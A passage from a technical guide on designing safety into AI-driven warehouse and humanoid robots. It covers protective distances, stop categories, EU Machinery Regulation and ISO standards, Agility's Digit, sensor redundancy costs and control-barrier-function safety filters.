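| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

The probability is only part of the requirement. Designers also have to show that the circuit has a suitable structure, that it detects its own faults, and that they have guarded against design errors. For the warehouse robot, the ratings might look like this:

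| Hazard | Injury | Exposure | Can people avoid it? | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base drives into a worker | Serious | Frequent | Usually | d |
| Heavy arm traps a hand against a shelf | Serious | Frequent | Hardly | e |
| Light, weak arm traps a hand against a shelf | Slight | Frequent | Hardly | c |
| Arm drops a crate when the power fails | Serious | Rare | Hardly | d |

These are judgements, and another team could easily choose a neighbouring level. Standards for particular kinds of machine often fix the level in advance. Still, the two arms show why ISO 12100 puts inherently safe design first. Choosing the lighter arm lowers the requirement from e to c, which allows a simpler and cheaper safety circuit, but the team can make that choice only before it buys the arm.

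Dangerous failures of a safety function at level d are rare on any one robot, but a fleet accumulates hours quickly. A thousand robots that each run 5,000 hours a year total 5 million hours, so the function could fail dangerously between about 0.5 and 5 times a year across the fleet. Most of those failures would hurt nobody, because a person also has to be in the way at that moment.

For a learned model, even level d is very hard to demonstrate. Engineers normally calculate the rate of dangerous failures from the known failure rates of components and the structure of the circuit, but there is no comparable data for a neural network. If they relied on testing alone, they would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million hours. This would take one robot 342 years, or a thousand robots running day and night about four months.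 In principle, the testing would have to start again whenever the company retrained the model.

This is a strong reason to leave protection to something simpler. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers this approach, using safety functions without AI to protect people from AI-controlled equipment. It also covers using AI inside the safety function, for which there is much less experience.

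### The protective distance

For the first hazard in the table, the safety function is to stop the base before it touches anyone. The team needs to know how far away a person can be when the robot has to start reacting. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, took over a formula for this from an earlier specification on collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066. It was written for robot arms, but the arithmetic is the same on wheels. With constant speeds and constant braking, it comes to:

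*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + ½*v*ᵣ*T*ₛ + *C* + *Z*

*v*ₕ is the person's speed and *v*ᵣ is the robot's. The reaction time *T*ᵣ lasts from the moment the person comes within range until the brakes start to work, so it includes sensing, computing and signalling. The stopping time *T*ₛ lasts from then until the robot stops. The person keeps walking throughout, which gives the first term. The robot travels at full speed during the reaction time and at half that speed on average while braking, which gives the next two terms. *C* allows for how far a body part can get past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and *Z* allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

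If the robot doesn't measure how fast people move, the usual assumption is a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The table uses this walking speed, a robot speed of 1.0 m/s and a stopping time of 0.3 s, and leaves out *C* and *Z*.

| Distance covered | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person, until the robot stands still | 0.64 m | 1.28 m |
| Robot, before braking | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
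| Robot, while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Total | 0.89 m | 1.93 m |

The extra 0.4 s adds 1.04 m because the robot and the worker approach each other at 2.6 m/s. The margins add to this, and *C* can be large because a scanner at ankle height detects a worker's leg, while the worker's outstretched hand may be most of an arm's length ahead of it.

A well-built robot can still take half a second to react. Suppose its perception model takes 0.25 s to process each image and then starts on the next. If a person steps out just after the camera has taken an image, the robot needs up to 0.25 s to finish processing that image and another 0.25 s to process the first image that shows the person.

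The team also can't easily make up for slow perception elsewhere. Even if the brakes stopped the robot instantly, a reaction time of 0.5 s would still require 1.30 m. Driving more slowly helps little, because the person doesn't slow down. To get back to 0.89 m with the same brakes, the robot would have to drive at about 0.09 m/s.

The customer needs more floor space for the slow model. If picking stations have to be a metre further apart, a row of forty is about 40 m longer. In the aisles, the robot gets less done because it stops for people who are still two metres away. Nobody notices this in a demonstration, where the robot has the room to itself. By the time a customer measures the building, the team may have built its software and training data around the model.

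Safety depends on the reaction time of the component that performs the safety function. If a separate laser scanner can stop the wheels within 0.1 s, safety doesn't limit how long the VLA takes to decide how to handle boxes. Leaving out the scanner to save money and having the main perception model do both jobs makes that model's reaction time matter for safety, and brings back the problem of demonstrating level d.

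### What European law requires, and when

As of December 2026, the Machinery Directive still applies in the European Union. The Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. Older guides may give 14 January, the date before a correction listed by IBF Solutions.

The Regulation's principle of safety integration covers more than the order of risk reduction. The manufacturer has to design the machine so that people can operate, adjust and maintain it without risk, taking foreseeable misuse into account. Its protective measures must aim to eliminate risk over the machine's whole foreseeable life, from transport to scrapping. Several of the detailed requirements affect the hardware of a robot like the one in the warehouse:

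- It must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. If the risk assessment calls for both, it needs both.
- Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop it, start it, or send it to a safe position remotely. If this supervisory function is off, the robot must not be able to operate.
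- Nothing that it holds may fall or fly out, so the gripper has to keep its grip when the power fails.
- A steering failure must not affect its safety.
- It must keep a log of the versions of safety software that anyone uploads after the sale, for five years after each upload.

All of this is cheap to read about in the first month, and some of it is expensive to discover in the third year.

The duties begin when a company places a robot on the market or puts it into service, including for its own use. Machines built for temporary research use in laboratories are exempt, and a company may show a non-compliant robot at a trade fair if a visible sign says so. A start-up can therefore build prototypes and show them to investors without meeting the requirements. But a pilot with working robots in a customer's warehouse probably counts as putting them into service.

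### When a change creates new duties

The Regulation also covers changes made after the sale. It defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including showing through a new conformity assessment that it meets the requirements. People who modify their own machine for private use are exempt.

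| Change to the warehouse robot | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer sends out a retrained model that its risk assessment covered | No | It planned the change |
| An integrator doubles the top speed and adds a longer-range scanner to the safety circuit | Probably | More risk, and a changed safety control system |
| A customer fits a taller mast that needs a counterweight | Probably | New measures for stability |
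| A customer adds a dynamic safety layer that only slows the robot down | Probably not | No new hazard and no added risk |

The last row matters for comparing safety designed in early with safety added later. The definition covers new capabilities that make a safety retrofit necessary, but not a retrofit that only reduces risk. However, it might cover a safety layer that swerves around people, since swerving could create a new hazard.

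Software changes fit the definition less well. If an unplanned update makes the VLA more likely to leave solvent next to a heater, it increases a risk that no guard, protective device or stronger frame would address. Read literally, the definition doesn't seem to cover this update, although the update may be more dangerous than a taller mast.

Manufacturers have good reason to plan updates early, because a foreseen change is not a substantial modification. European Union lawmakers write in the preamble that the risk assessment should cover software updates foreseen at the time of sale. A company could list the grippers, objects and speeds it expects to add over the next few years and assess the risks of each. A statement like "we may improve the model" would presumably not be enough, because nobody can assess the risks of an unspecified improvement.

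### The AI rules

The Regulation requires manufacturers to have an outside body assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", though they can assess most other machinery themselves. It doesn't define "self-evolving". The term surely covers a robot that keeps learning while it works, but it's arguable whether it covers a VLA that changes only when the company retrains it. A team can largely avoid the question by using a scanner and a conventional safety controller (a separate computer that can halt the machine) to stop the robot.

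The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of requirements, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped most of the Act's obligations from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for them exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

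Not every robot with a VLA will fall under these requirements. AI in a product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the law also requires an outside assessment. The Omnibus limits safety functions to AI whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, which excludes AI meant only for automation or convenience. But a component whose failure endangers people still counts as a safety component, and a VLA that swings a heavy arm could well be one. Whether the VLA is high-risk may therefore depend on whether the law requires an outside assessment, which again depends on whether the team has given the safety function to a learned model.

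### Finished and unfinished standards

Standards are voluntary in this system, but if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose), authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to make its own case that the machine meets them.

In 2025, ISO published both parts of the revised ISO 10218, the main safety standard for robot arms. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, workpieces and surroundings. The revision makes the functional safety requirements more explicit than in the 2011 edition and adds requirements for cybersecurity.

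But the warehouse robot also drives, and according to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which are similar but not the same kind of machine. The nearest fit is ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* (26058-1), which was still a working draft in mid-2026. The draft excludes loads whose nature can lead to dangerous situations, such as acids and molten metals. That exclusion arguably covers a can of solvent, so even the finished standard may not help with the heater.

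Robots that have to balance are in a more difficult position. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will cover robots on legs or balancing wheels that could become unstable without power. Cutting the power, the usual emergency response, may make such a robot fall on someone. The standard was a committee draft in mid-2026, and a European version has been in preparation since January. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that none of the five ISO texts reviewed for humanoid and legged robots had been published.

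ISO/IEC TS 22440 is the specification to watch for AI inside safety functions. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will set requirements for the same uses of AI that the 2024 technical report only describes, and engineers are to use it alongside existing functional-safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists the project as registered in May 2024.

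A draft guideline from China's industry ministry proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, in areas that include testing, interfaces and safety governance (Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026)). The public comment period ended on 23 September 2026. A government initiative from June aims for the capacity to deploy humanoids on a 10,000-unit scale by the end of 2026, before the target date for the standards.

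| Text | Covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold or put into service in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI requirements to be added to it | High-risk AI in machinery | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robot arms and their applications | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 26058-1 | Industrial mobile robots | Working draft in mid-2026 |
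| ISO 25785-1 | Robots that balance actively | Committee draft in mid-2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 | AI and functional safety | Project registered in May 2024 |
| Chinese humanoid standards | Humanoid robots | Draft guideline, August 2026 |

### Is early compliance a gamble?

Because so much is unfinished, a start-up could reasonably decide to wait. If it designs a robot around a draft standard and the committee then changes the draft, the company has to pay for design work twice. In the formula for when early work is worthwhile, an unfinished standard raises *r*, the chance of having to redo the work.

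The Omnibus is good evidence for this view, because companies that had waited were better off, at least on paperwork. A company that spent 2025 preparing a separate AI Act assessment for its machines now has to fit some of that work into a different law with a later deadline. EU lawmakers said they delayed the date partly because standards and guidance were late, and warned that keeping the original date could significantly increase costs.

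But the same lawmakers did not change the start date of the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes that harmonised standards on AI in machinery don't exist yet but that the essential requirements still apply in full. A company that wants to sell robots in Europe in February 2027 therefore can't wait for committees to write the standards. If the state of the art doesn't allow the company to meet an objective, the regulation gives it some relief, but it must still come as close as possible.

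How much early work is at risk depends on where each requirement comes from. The protective distance comes from walking speed and braking, and a committee might change the margins but not the kinematics. The requirement about the crouching worker comes from the team's analysis of its own aisle. For requirements like these, *r* is close to zero as long as the robot and its task stay the same. For document formats, prescribed test procedures, and the evidence an assessor will accept for a learned safety function, *r* is much higher. A team loses little by putting these off, provided it keeps the test data and logs it will later need to write the documents.

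Setting safety requirements early is a gamble for a humanoid's builders because no finished standard specifies how much room to leave for a fall, or what counts as a safe state for a machine that can't simply switch off. The answers affect the robot's weight and height and the layout of the building around it. Research offers limited guidance. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus on physical safety and fewer on standards, which lag behind the technology. Builders must therefore make their own assumptions and leave some margin for error.

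It helps to record the reason for each requirement. If the team records only that the scanner sits 20 cm above the floor because a draft standard requires it, nobody will know what to do when the draft changes. If the team also records that a higher scanner would miss a person lying in the aisle, they can check whether the new text still covers that hazard.

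## Choosing hardware and a way to stop

The protective distance depends on how quickly a robot can stop, and no software update can make it stop faster than its brakes and tyres allow. The team sets that limit, and several others like it, when choosing the hardware.

### What the body settles

Weight is probably the hardest property to change later, because so many other parts are sized for it. A heavier arm needs stronger motors, the motors need a bigger battery, and the base needs stronger brakes to stop the added weight. Doubling a robot's weight also doubles its energy in a collision at the same speed.

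A robot's joints must be strong enough for its job. To hold a 10 kg box, the warehouse robot's arm has to push up with about 98 N in addition to supporting its own weight, and the same motors can press a person's hand against a shelf at least that hard. Software can cap the force, but the cap is only as reliable as the software and the sensors it uses. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* lists force-limited motors among the features humanoids will need to work close to people, along with vision, touch and proximity sensing.

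Compliance is how far the robot gives way when it hits something. In a simple model of a collision, the peak force is *v*√(*km*), where *v* is the speed, *m* is the moving mass, and *k* is the combined stiffness of the robot's surface and the person's body. If an arm with a moving mass of 5 kg hits someone at 1 m/s and *k* is 10,000 N/m, the peak force is about 224 N. Padding that cuts *k* to a quarter halves the force, and it is one of the few changes to the robot's body that a team can easily make late. Springs inside the joints also soften a collision, but they change how the arm moves, so the team would have to retune the control software and perhaps collect new training data.

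Other parts are hard to add mainly because they need room:

| Part | What a late addition requires |
|---|---|
| Brakes | Space beside the motor or gearbox, and motors that can carry the extra weight |
| Sensors | Mounting points with a view that the arm, the load and the robot's own body don't block |
| Redundant wiring | A second cable through joints that may have no space for one |
| Backup power | A second source, and a switch that works when the main battery fails |
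| Safety controller | Space, power, cooling and a direct way to stop the motors |

Many motor drives, the electronics that feed current to a motor, have a "safe torque off" input that directly removes the motor's force, whatever the main computer commands. This input is easy to overlook when choosing drives. If the team buys cheaper drives without it, adding a safety controller later means replacing the drives or putting switches into the power lines.

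### Braking distance

Suppose a customer finds 1.0 m/s too slow and wants the warehouse robot to drive at 1.5 m/s. With constant braking, the robot stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*, where *a* is the deceleration. As before, a person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s.

| Deceleration | Time to stop | Robot travels | Person walks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 1.5 s | 1.125 m | 2.4 m | 3.525 m |
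| 3 m/s² | 0.5 s | 0.375 m | 0.8 m | 1.175 m |

Braking three times as hard shortens the total distance by 2.35 m. About two thirds of that reduction comes from the person having one second less to walk. The total doesn't include reaction time, and each tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.31 m at these speeds.

Stronger brakes alone may not achieve 3 m/s². The tyres need a coefficient of friction of at least 0.31, which dry concrete provides easily but an oily floor may not. The robot will also start to tip forward if the deceleration exceeds *g* × *b*/*h*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *h* is the height of the centre of mass, and *b* is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass forward to the front wheels.

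If the robot weighs 150 kg, with *h* at 0.8 m and *b* at 0.25 m, it can brake at up to 3.07 m/s², just enough for an emergency stop at 3 m/s². But if the arm holds a 10 kg box at a height of 1.5 m and 0.6 m in front of the centre of mass, the limit drops to about 2.5 m/s², and the same stop could tip the robot onto the person it is trying to avoid. Before building the chassis, the team can lengthen the base or put the battery lower. Afterwards, it can still program the robot to carry boxes low and close to its body, or to drive more slowly when that isn't possible.

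### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories:

- In a category 0 stop, the control system cuts power to the motors immediately.
- In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to a controlled halt, and then the control system cuts the power.
- In a category 2 stop, the motors bring the machine to a controlled halt and keep their power, so they can hold it in place.

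An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a fault can restart a machine whose motors still have power.

For a wheeled robot on a level floor, a category 0 stop usually works well. Springs clamp the robot's brakes shut, and electricity holds the brakes open while it drives. If someone presses the stop button, a cable is cut or the battery dies, the brakes close and the robot stops upright. The main exceptions are robots without such brakes, which roll on, and robots that brake so hard they tip over.

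A walking robot stays up only because its motors constantly correct its balance. If they lose power, the knees fold. Brakes in the joints don't prevent a fall, since a robot that freezes halfway through a step topples over. If its centre of mass were 0.9 m above the floor and 5 cm off balance, it would be 50 cm off after about a second.

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that if a robot falls when it is stopped, the fall can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. A study group on humanoids at the IEEE, an engineers' association, ranked physical stability as the main safety problem, according to MIT Technology Review.

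Legged robots therefore need a category 1 stop, in which they crouch or sit before the power goes off. This takes little energy. If sitting down takes 2 seconds at 1 kW, a backup battery has to supply about half a watt-hour. But the motors, the drives, the balance sensors and the software that coordinates them must all keep working during the stop. A separate safety controller can order the robot to sit, though the order won't help if the balancing software has failed.

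### Digit in its first four versions

Digit is a two-legged robot that moves plastic bins in warehouses and factories. Its maker, Agility Robotics of Oregon, introduced it in 2019 and released the fourth version in 2023, according to Contrary Research. The company's own article, *Built for the Real World*, gives the fullest account of how Digit's safety systems developed, and is unusually frank for a company article.

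Agility began as a small academic research team that worked far from the public, and it admits that safety was then "far from a priority". The third version of Digit still had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. Someone could halt the robot from a distance, but only if they were watching, recognised the danger and pressed the button. If they took one second to react, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 1.5 m before it began to stop. If the button cut the power immediately, the robot would also fall.

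Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. This was better than a button alone, but Digit fell over when communication with it failed. The article doesn't explain why, but presumably the system followed the usual fail-safe rule of stopping the robot whenever the connection is lost. Safety systems do this because they can't distinguish a broken connection from a real emergency. For a wheeled robot, the stop is only an annoying interruption, but it could make Digit fall, so a weak radio signal could create a new hazard.

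Only Agility seems to have described this problem publicly. Its account is fairly believable because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing fault. Outsiders have also seen Digits fall, though not necessarily for this reason. One collapsed while stacking boxes at the ProMat trade show in 2023, and the video spread widely (IEEE Spectrum's *Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics share their thoughts on falling bots*). Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, was "way too close" to another when it fell and hasn't dared approach a walking one since, according to *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots*.

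In the next design, Agility moved the safety controller into the robot. This controller is a safety programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that can step in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. Agility combined it with a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt if communication fails, and a pendant the customer's staff can use to intervene.

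The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) adds that the PLC's safety functions meet performance level d and that the robot has an emergency stop button on its body. The robot also has a protocol that carries safety signals over its ordinary data network, which reduces the need for separate wiring. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* likewise reports that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling. Both articles appear to rely on the company's information, so they help date the features but aren't evidence of independent testing.

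This upgrade came in spring 2025, between the fourth and fifth versions, so Agility could fix the external controller's worst flaw without designing a whole new robot. This suggests that a robot built without an onboard safety controller can get one later. But Agility builds the robot itself and could change any part of it to fit the controller, which would have been much harder for a customer or an outside integrator.

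Even with the PLC and the controlled stop, it wasn't safe to stand near Digit, because the robot can't stop for a person until something detects one. Agility has kept every humanoid it deployed inside a fenced area called a work cell. Melonee Wise, then the company's chief product officer, told Tech Briefs that it couldn't just copy the methods of wheeled warehouse robots. Those robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact with things, whereas a humanoid has to balance actively and pick things up. She also listed payload control and safe grippers among the unsolved problems.

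The fence keeps people away from the robot with very little engineering work, but it takes up floor space and limits the robot to jobs inside it. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said a customer can't put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls" (Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026)). If the dimensions are in feet, 150 enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 m²), not counting the aisles between them.

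### Digit 5

Agility unveiled the fifth version of its humanoid robot on 15 September 2026. It is meant to detect people and respond to them without a fence between them. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), drawing on a promotional video, reports that the robot steps out of the way, stands still or sits down, depending on the situation. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves.

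A humanoid that stops by standing still needs power to keep its balance, so this is something like a category 2 stop. Once it has sat down, it can lose power without falling, as a wheeled robot can at almost any time. But sitting down takes longer. If it takes 2 seconds, a person walking towards the robot covers 3.2 m in that time, so the robot has to detect the person from further away.

An onboard computer, NVIDIA's IGX Thor, runs the detection software, and an independent safety controller can intervene without a cloud connection. Agility co-founder Jonathan Hurst says that safety decisions stay on the robot while the company's cloud software coordinates the fleet (MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026)). Keeping these decisions on the robot avoids the weakness of the old external controller.

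Agility is also bringing back some equipment outside the robot. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility's partner FORT Robotics provides a stop pendant and systems that extend detection beyond Digit's own sensors. For example, a wall camera could detect a worker around a corner. This setup is safe as long as losing the connection makes Digit slow down or sit without cutting its power.

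Digit 5's better sensors should make an accident less likely, but its extra weight makes a fall on someone worse. It weighs 129 kg, whereas The Robot Report gave about 140 lb (64 kg) for an earlier version. Its lifting capacity rose much less, from about 35 lb (16 kg) to 50 lb (23 kg). If the centre of mass is at half the robot's height, a fall releases about 1,100 J, roughly twice as much as before and as much as a 10 kg crate dropped from 11 m.

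| Safety design | What it improved | What it left or introduced | New version needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote emergency stop | A person could halt the robot from a distance | Depended on someone watching | No |
| External safety controller | Better safety control than a button alone | Falls when communication failed | Apparently not |
| Onboard PLC with category 1 stop | Controlled stop if software or communication fails | No detection of people | No |
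| Work cell | Kept people away | Lost floor space and fewer possible tasks | No |
| Detection, avoidance and sitting | Meant to replace the fence | Reliance on AI, and a much heavier robot | Yes |

The last row is still a plan. In November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news described cooperative safety as a development objective, with early access for customers in the first half of 2027 and general availability at the end of that year. The logistics company GXO will open two new Digit sites in early 2027 with the fourth version and switch to the fifth when it is available. The switch suggests that Agility doesn't plan to add the new detection system to its existing robots, though customers may also want the new version for its stronger legs and faster charging.

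Agility Robotics defines "cooperative safety" as working in the same space as people "at a safe distance" without barriers. This is more modest than some headlines imply, since it doesn't mean that the company's Digit robot can hand someone a box.

There is little outside evidence. Agility Robotics announced in a November 2025 headline on its website that Digit had passed a safety field inspection recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. But that was before Digit 5, when all the deployed robots worked behind barriers. The company reports more than 65,000 hours of operation with customers, which is about 2% of the 3 million failure-free hours needed to demonstrate level d by testing alone. Those hours also came from fenced robots, so they are weak evidence of how well a new robot detects people.

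Agility has a large financial stake in the new design. In 2025 it had revenue of about $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million. It went public in November 2026 with more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, which depend on contractual milestones, features and specifications. The company also leads and contributes to work on the unfinished standard for balancing robots, so it is helping to write the rules for its own product. Its experience is relevant, but customers should want someone else to check the result.

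Both sides of the argument over early safety can cite Digit's history. Agility postponed human detection for years and still deployed robots, because it could use a fence as a cheap substitute. Diez says those deployments shaped the new design, and Damion Shelton, another founder, told a US Senate subcommittee that starting in controlled environments is the fastest and most responsible path (Shelton, 2026). The computer Agility now uses didn't exist in 2019, so the company couldn't have chosen it then.

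On the other hand, the fence kept Digit out of most of the warehouse, and the version meant to work without one is a substantial redesign. Agility hasn't published what the safety part of that redesign cost, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving room for more sensors and a larger computer in 2019 would have saved money.

### A computer that detects people

Wheeled robots usually detect people with a certified laser scanner, which sweeps a flat plane just above the floor. This is awkward on a walking robot because its body tilts and sways and its legs swing through the scanner's view. Digit 5 instead uses vision-based sensors and relies on an AI model to find people in the data.

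A safety computer can detect that a memory cell has failed or a calculation has gone wrong, and then trigger a stop. But it can't detect that the model has missed a worker crouching behind a pallet in a good image, so certifying the computer doesn't certify that the model will detect people.

NVIDIA says that it and Agility will check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against several standards in NVIDIA's own inspection laboratory, before "final third-party certification". The list of standards includes the 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, which sets no requirements. NVIDIA sells the computer and is an investor in Agility (Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI*), so the third-party certification matters a good deal.

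Agility Robotics itself argues that developers should measure how often such models fail and why, then keep monitoring them in use, because performance can drift and customers' sites will contain conditions nobody anticipated. This is sensible, and it means developers will get some of the evidence only after people have started working near the robot.

### Certified parts or cheaper sensors

Safety-rated parts cost more than ordinary ones, and Sharif, the 3Laws executive who wants software boundaries to replace cages, argues that they also limit performance. He would instead use several kinds of cheaper sensors and validate the safety function as a whole. He says this approach fits ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines the performance levels, and that the underlying safety system must behave predictably even when the AI's perception fails.

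The value of redundant sensors depends on how often they fail together. Suppose two sensors each miss one person in 100. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as dust or a dark jacket, they both miss the same person about once in 925 encounters. A third sensor with the same weakness barely helps, because the shared misses alone occur once in 1,000 encounters.

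This is why Sharif asks for different kinds of sensor. Cameras work poorly in the dark and laser scanners detect glass poorly, so a camera and a laser scanner should share fewer blind spots than two cameras. If only 1% of the misses have a shared cause, the rate at which both sensors miss falls to about one in 5,000.

To be 95% confident that two sensors miss the same person less than once in 10,000 encounters, a team needs about 30,000 realistic trials without a joint miss, which is expensive. The supplier of certified parts has already done much of the equivalent work and spread its cost over many customers. A team that buys these parts still has to validate the complete safety function, but it starts from known failure rates.

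Certified parts cost more per robot, but an array requires more spending before the first robot ships. Real prices for comparable safety systems are hard to find, and Sharif gives none. In this invented example, certified sensing costs $8,000 per robot, while an array costs $2,000 per robot plus $1.2 million for validation.

| Robots built | Certified parts | Cheaper array |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.4 million | $1.3 million |
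| 200 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| 1,000 | $8 million | $3.2 million |

With these figures, a start-up that builds 50 robots should buy certified parts, and a company that builds a thousand should consider the array. The array looks worse if the company changes its sensors often, since each change may require another round of trials. If the company had to repeat all the trials four times, the array would cost $8 million for a thousand robots and would no longer be cheaper than certified parts.

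Competition makes the price per robot harder to ignore. Shelton told the senators that a capable Chinese humanoid, in which researchers had found a serious security flaw, was on sale in the United States for less than $20,000. An $8,000 sensing package would add at least 40% to the price of such a robot.

Vendors have a commercial interest in each approach. Makers of certified scanners and controllers benefit when customers distrust ordinary sensors, and 3Laws sells a software alternative to fixed cages. Agility is using both approaches, combining a safety PLC and FORT's industrial equipment with AI-based detection. This is probably sensible for a first product, because the certified parts can handle the stop while the newer sensors reduce how often it is needed.

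## Building a safety filter and training with it

A safety filter, such as the dynamic layer that Singletary recommends, corrects only the actions that would lead to an unsafe state. The robot can therefore keep working, whereas a certified stop protects people by halting the work. A team can add a filter to a finished robot or train the robot's model with the filter running, and several research groups have measured how much difference the choice makes.

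### The smallest safe correction

To build a filter with control barrier functions, engineers choose a function *h* of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. For a robot that must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall, they can use *h* = *d* − 0.5, where *d* is its distance from the wall in meters. The states with *h* ≥ 0 make up the safe set.

Checking only the current value of *h* would be too late, because a robot at 0.51 m that is driving at 1 m/s is about to leave the safe set. The filter therefore limits how fast *h* can fall:

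d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The engineers also choose *α*, a positive number with the unit "per second". *h* is allowed to fall quickly when it is large, but not at all when it is 0. If the robot always obeys this condition, then after *t* seconds *h* is at least *h*(0) × e^(−*αt*), which shrinks but never reaches zero, so a robot that starts inside the safe set stays there.

When the robot drives straight at the wall at speed *v*, *h* falls at rate *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ *α*(*d* − 0.5). The table shows the result for *α* = 1 per second when the VLA keeps proposing 1.0 m/s.

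| Distance from the wall | Speed limit | Speed the robot drives |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

The filter does nothing until the robot is 1.5 m away. Three seconds later, the robot is 5 cm short of the 0.5 m line and moving slowly.

On a floor, the robot can obey the condition in many ways, and the filter picks the velocity closest to the proposed one. Let *u* be the proposed velocity and *a* the gradient of *h*, which points in the direction in which *h* rises fastest. If the robot moves at velocity *u*, *h* changes at the rate *a*·*u*, so the proposal is acceptable if *a*·*u* ≥ −*αh*. The acceptable velocities all lie on one side of a straight boundary. From a proposal on the wrong side, the shortest way to the boundary is at right angles to it, which means adding a multiple *λ* of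 *a*. Setting *a*·(*u* + *λa*) equal to −*αh* gives:

*λ* = −(*αh* + *a*·*u*) / |*a*|²

Suppose the robot is 0.7 m from the wall, and the VLA outputs a velocity of 0.6 m/s towards the wall and 0.8 m/s along it. Then *αh* is 0.2, *a*·*u* is −0.6, and *λ* is 0.4. The filter reduces the robot's speed towards the wall to 0.2 m/s and leaves its speed along the wall at 0.8 m/s.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula at every step of a robot's training because it takes little computation. With several obstacles or a more complicated robot, the software usually has to solve a small optimisation problem instead.

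### How the guarantee fails

The proof applies to the robot described by the equations. A real one can differ from it in ways that matter. Suppose the robot approaches the wall at 1.5 m/s, *α* is 1 per second, and the VLA never stops proposing 1.5 m/s:

- If each distance reading is half a second old, the real distance is only 1.25 m when the filter reads 2.0 m and begins to slow the robot. The robot crosses the 0.5 m line and gets to about 0.44 m from the wall before the filter backs it away.
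- If worn brakes can slow the robot by only 0.5 m/s², it needs 2.25 m to stop. It has 2.0 m, so it hits the wall at 0.5 m/s.
- If the floor slopes, and the robot rolls towards the wall 0.1 m/s faster than the filter's model predicts, it settles 0.4 m from the wall. There the filter commands a slow reverse that only cancels out the slope.

A margin of 10 cm would cover the old readings and the slope. For the worn brakes, the engineers would have to lower *α* to about 0.67, so that the filter starts slowing the robot 2.75 m from the wall. They can only do this if they know the brakes are worn.

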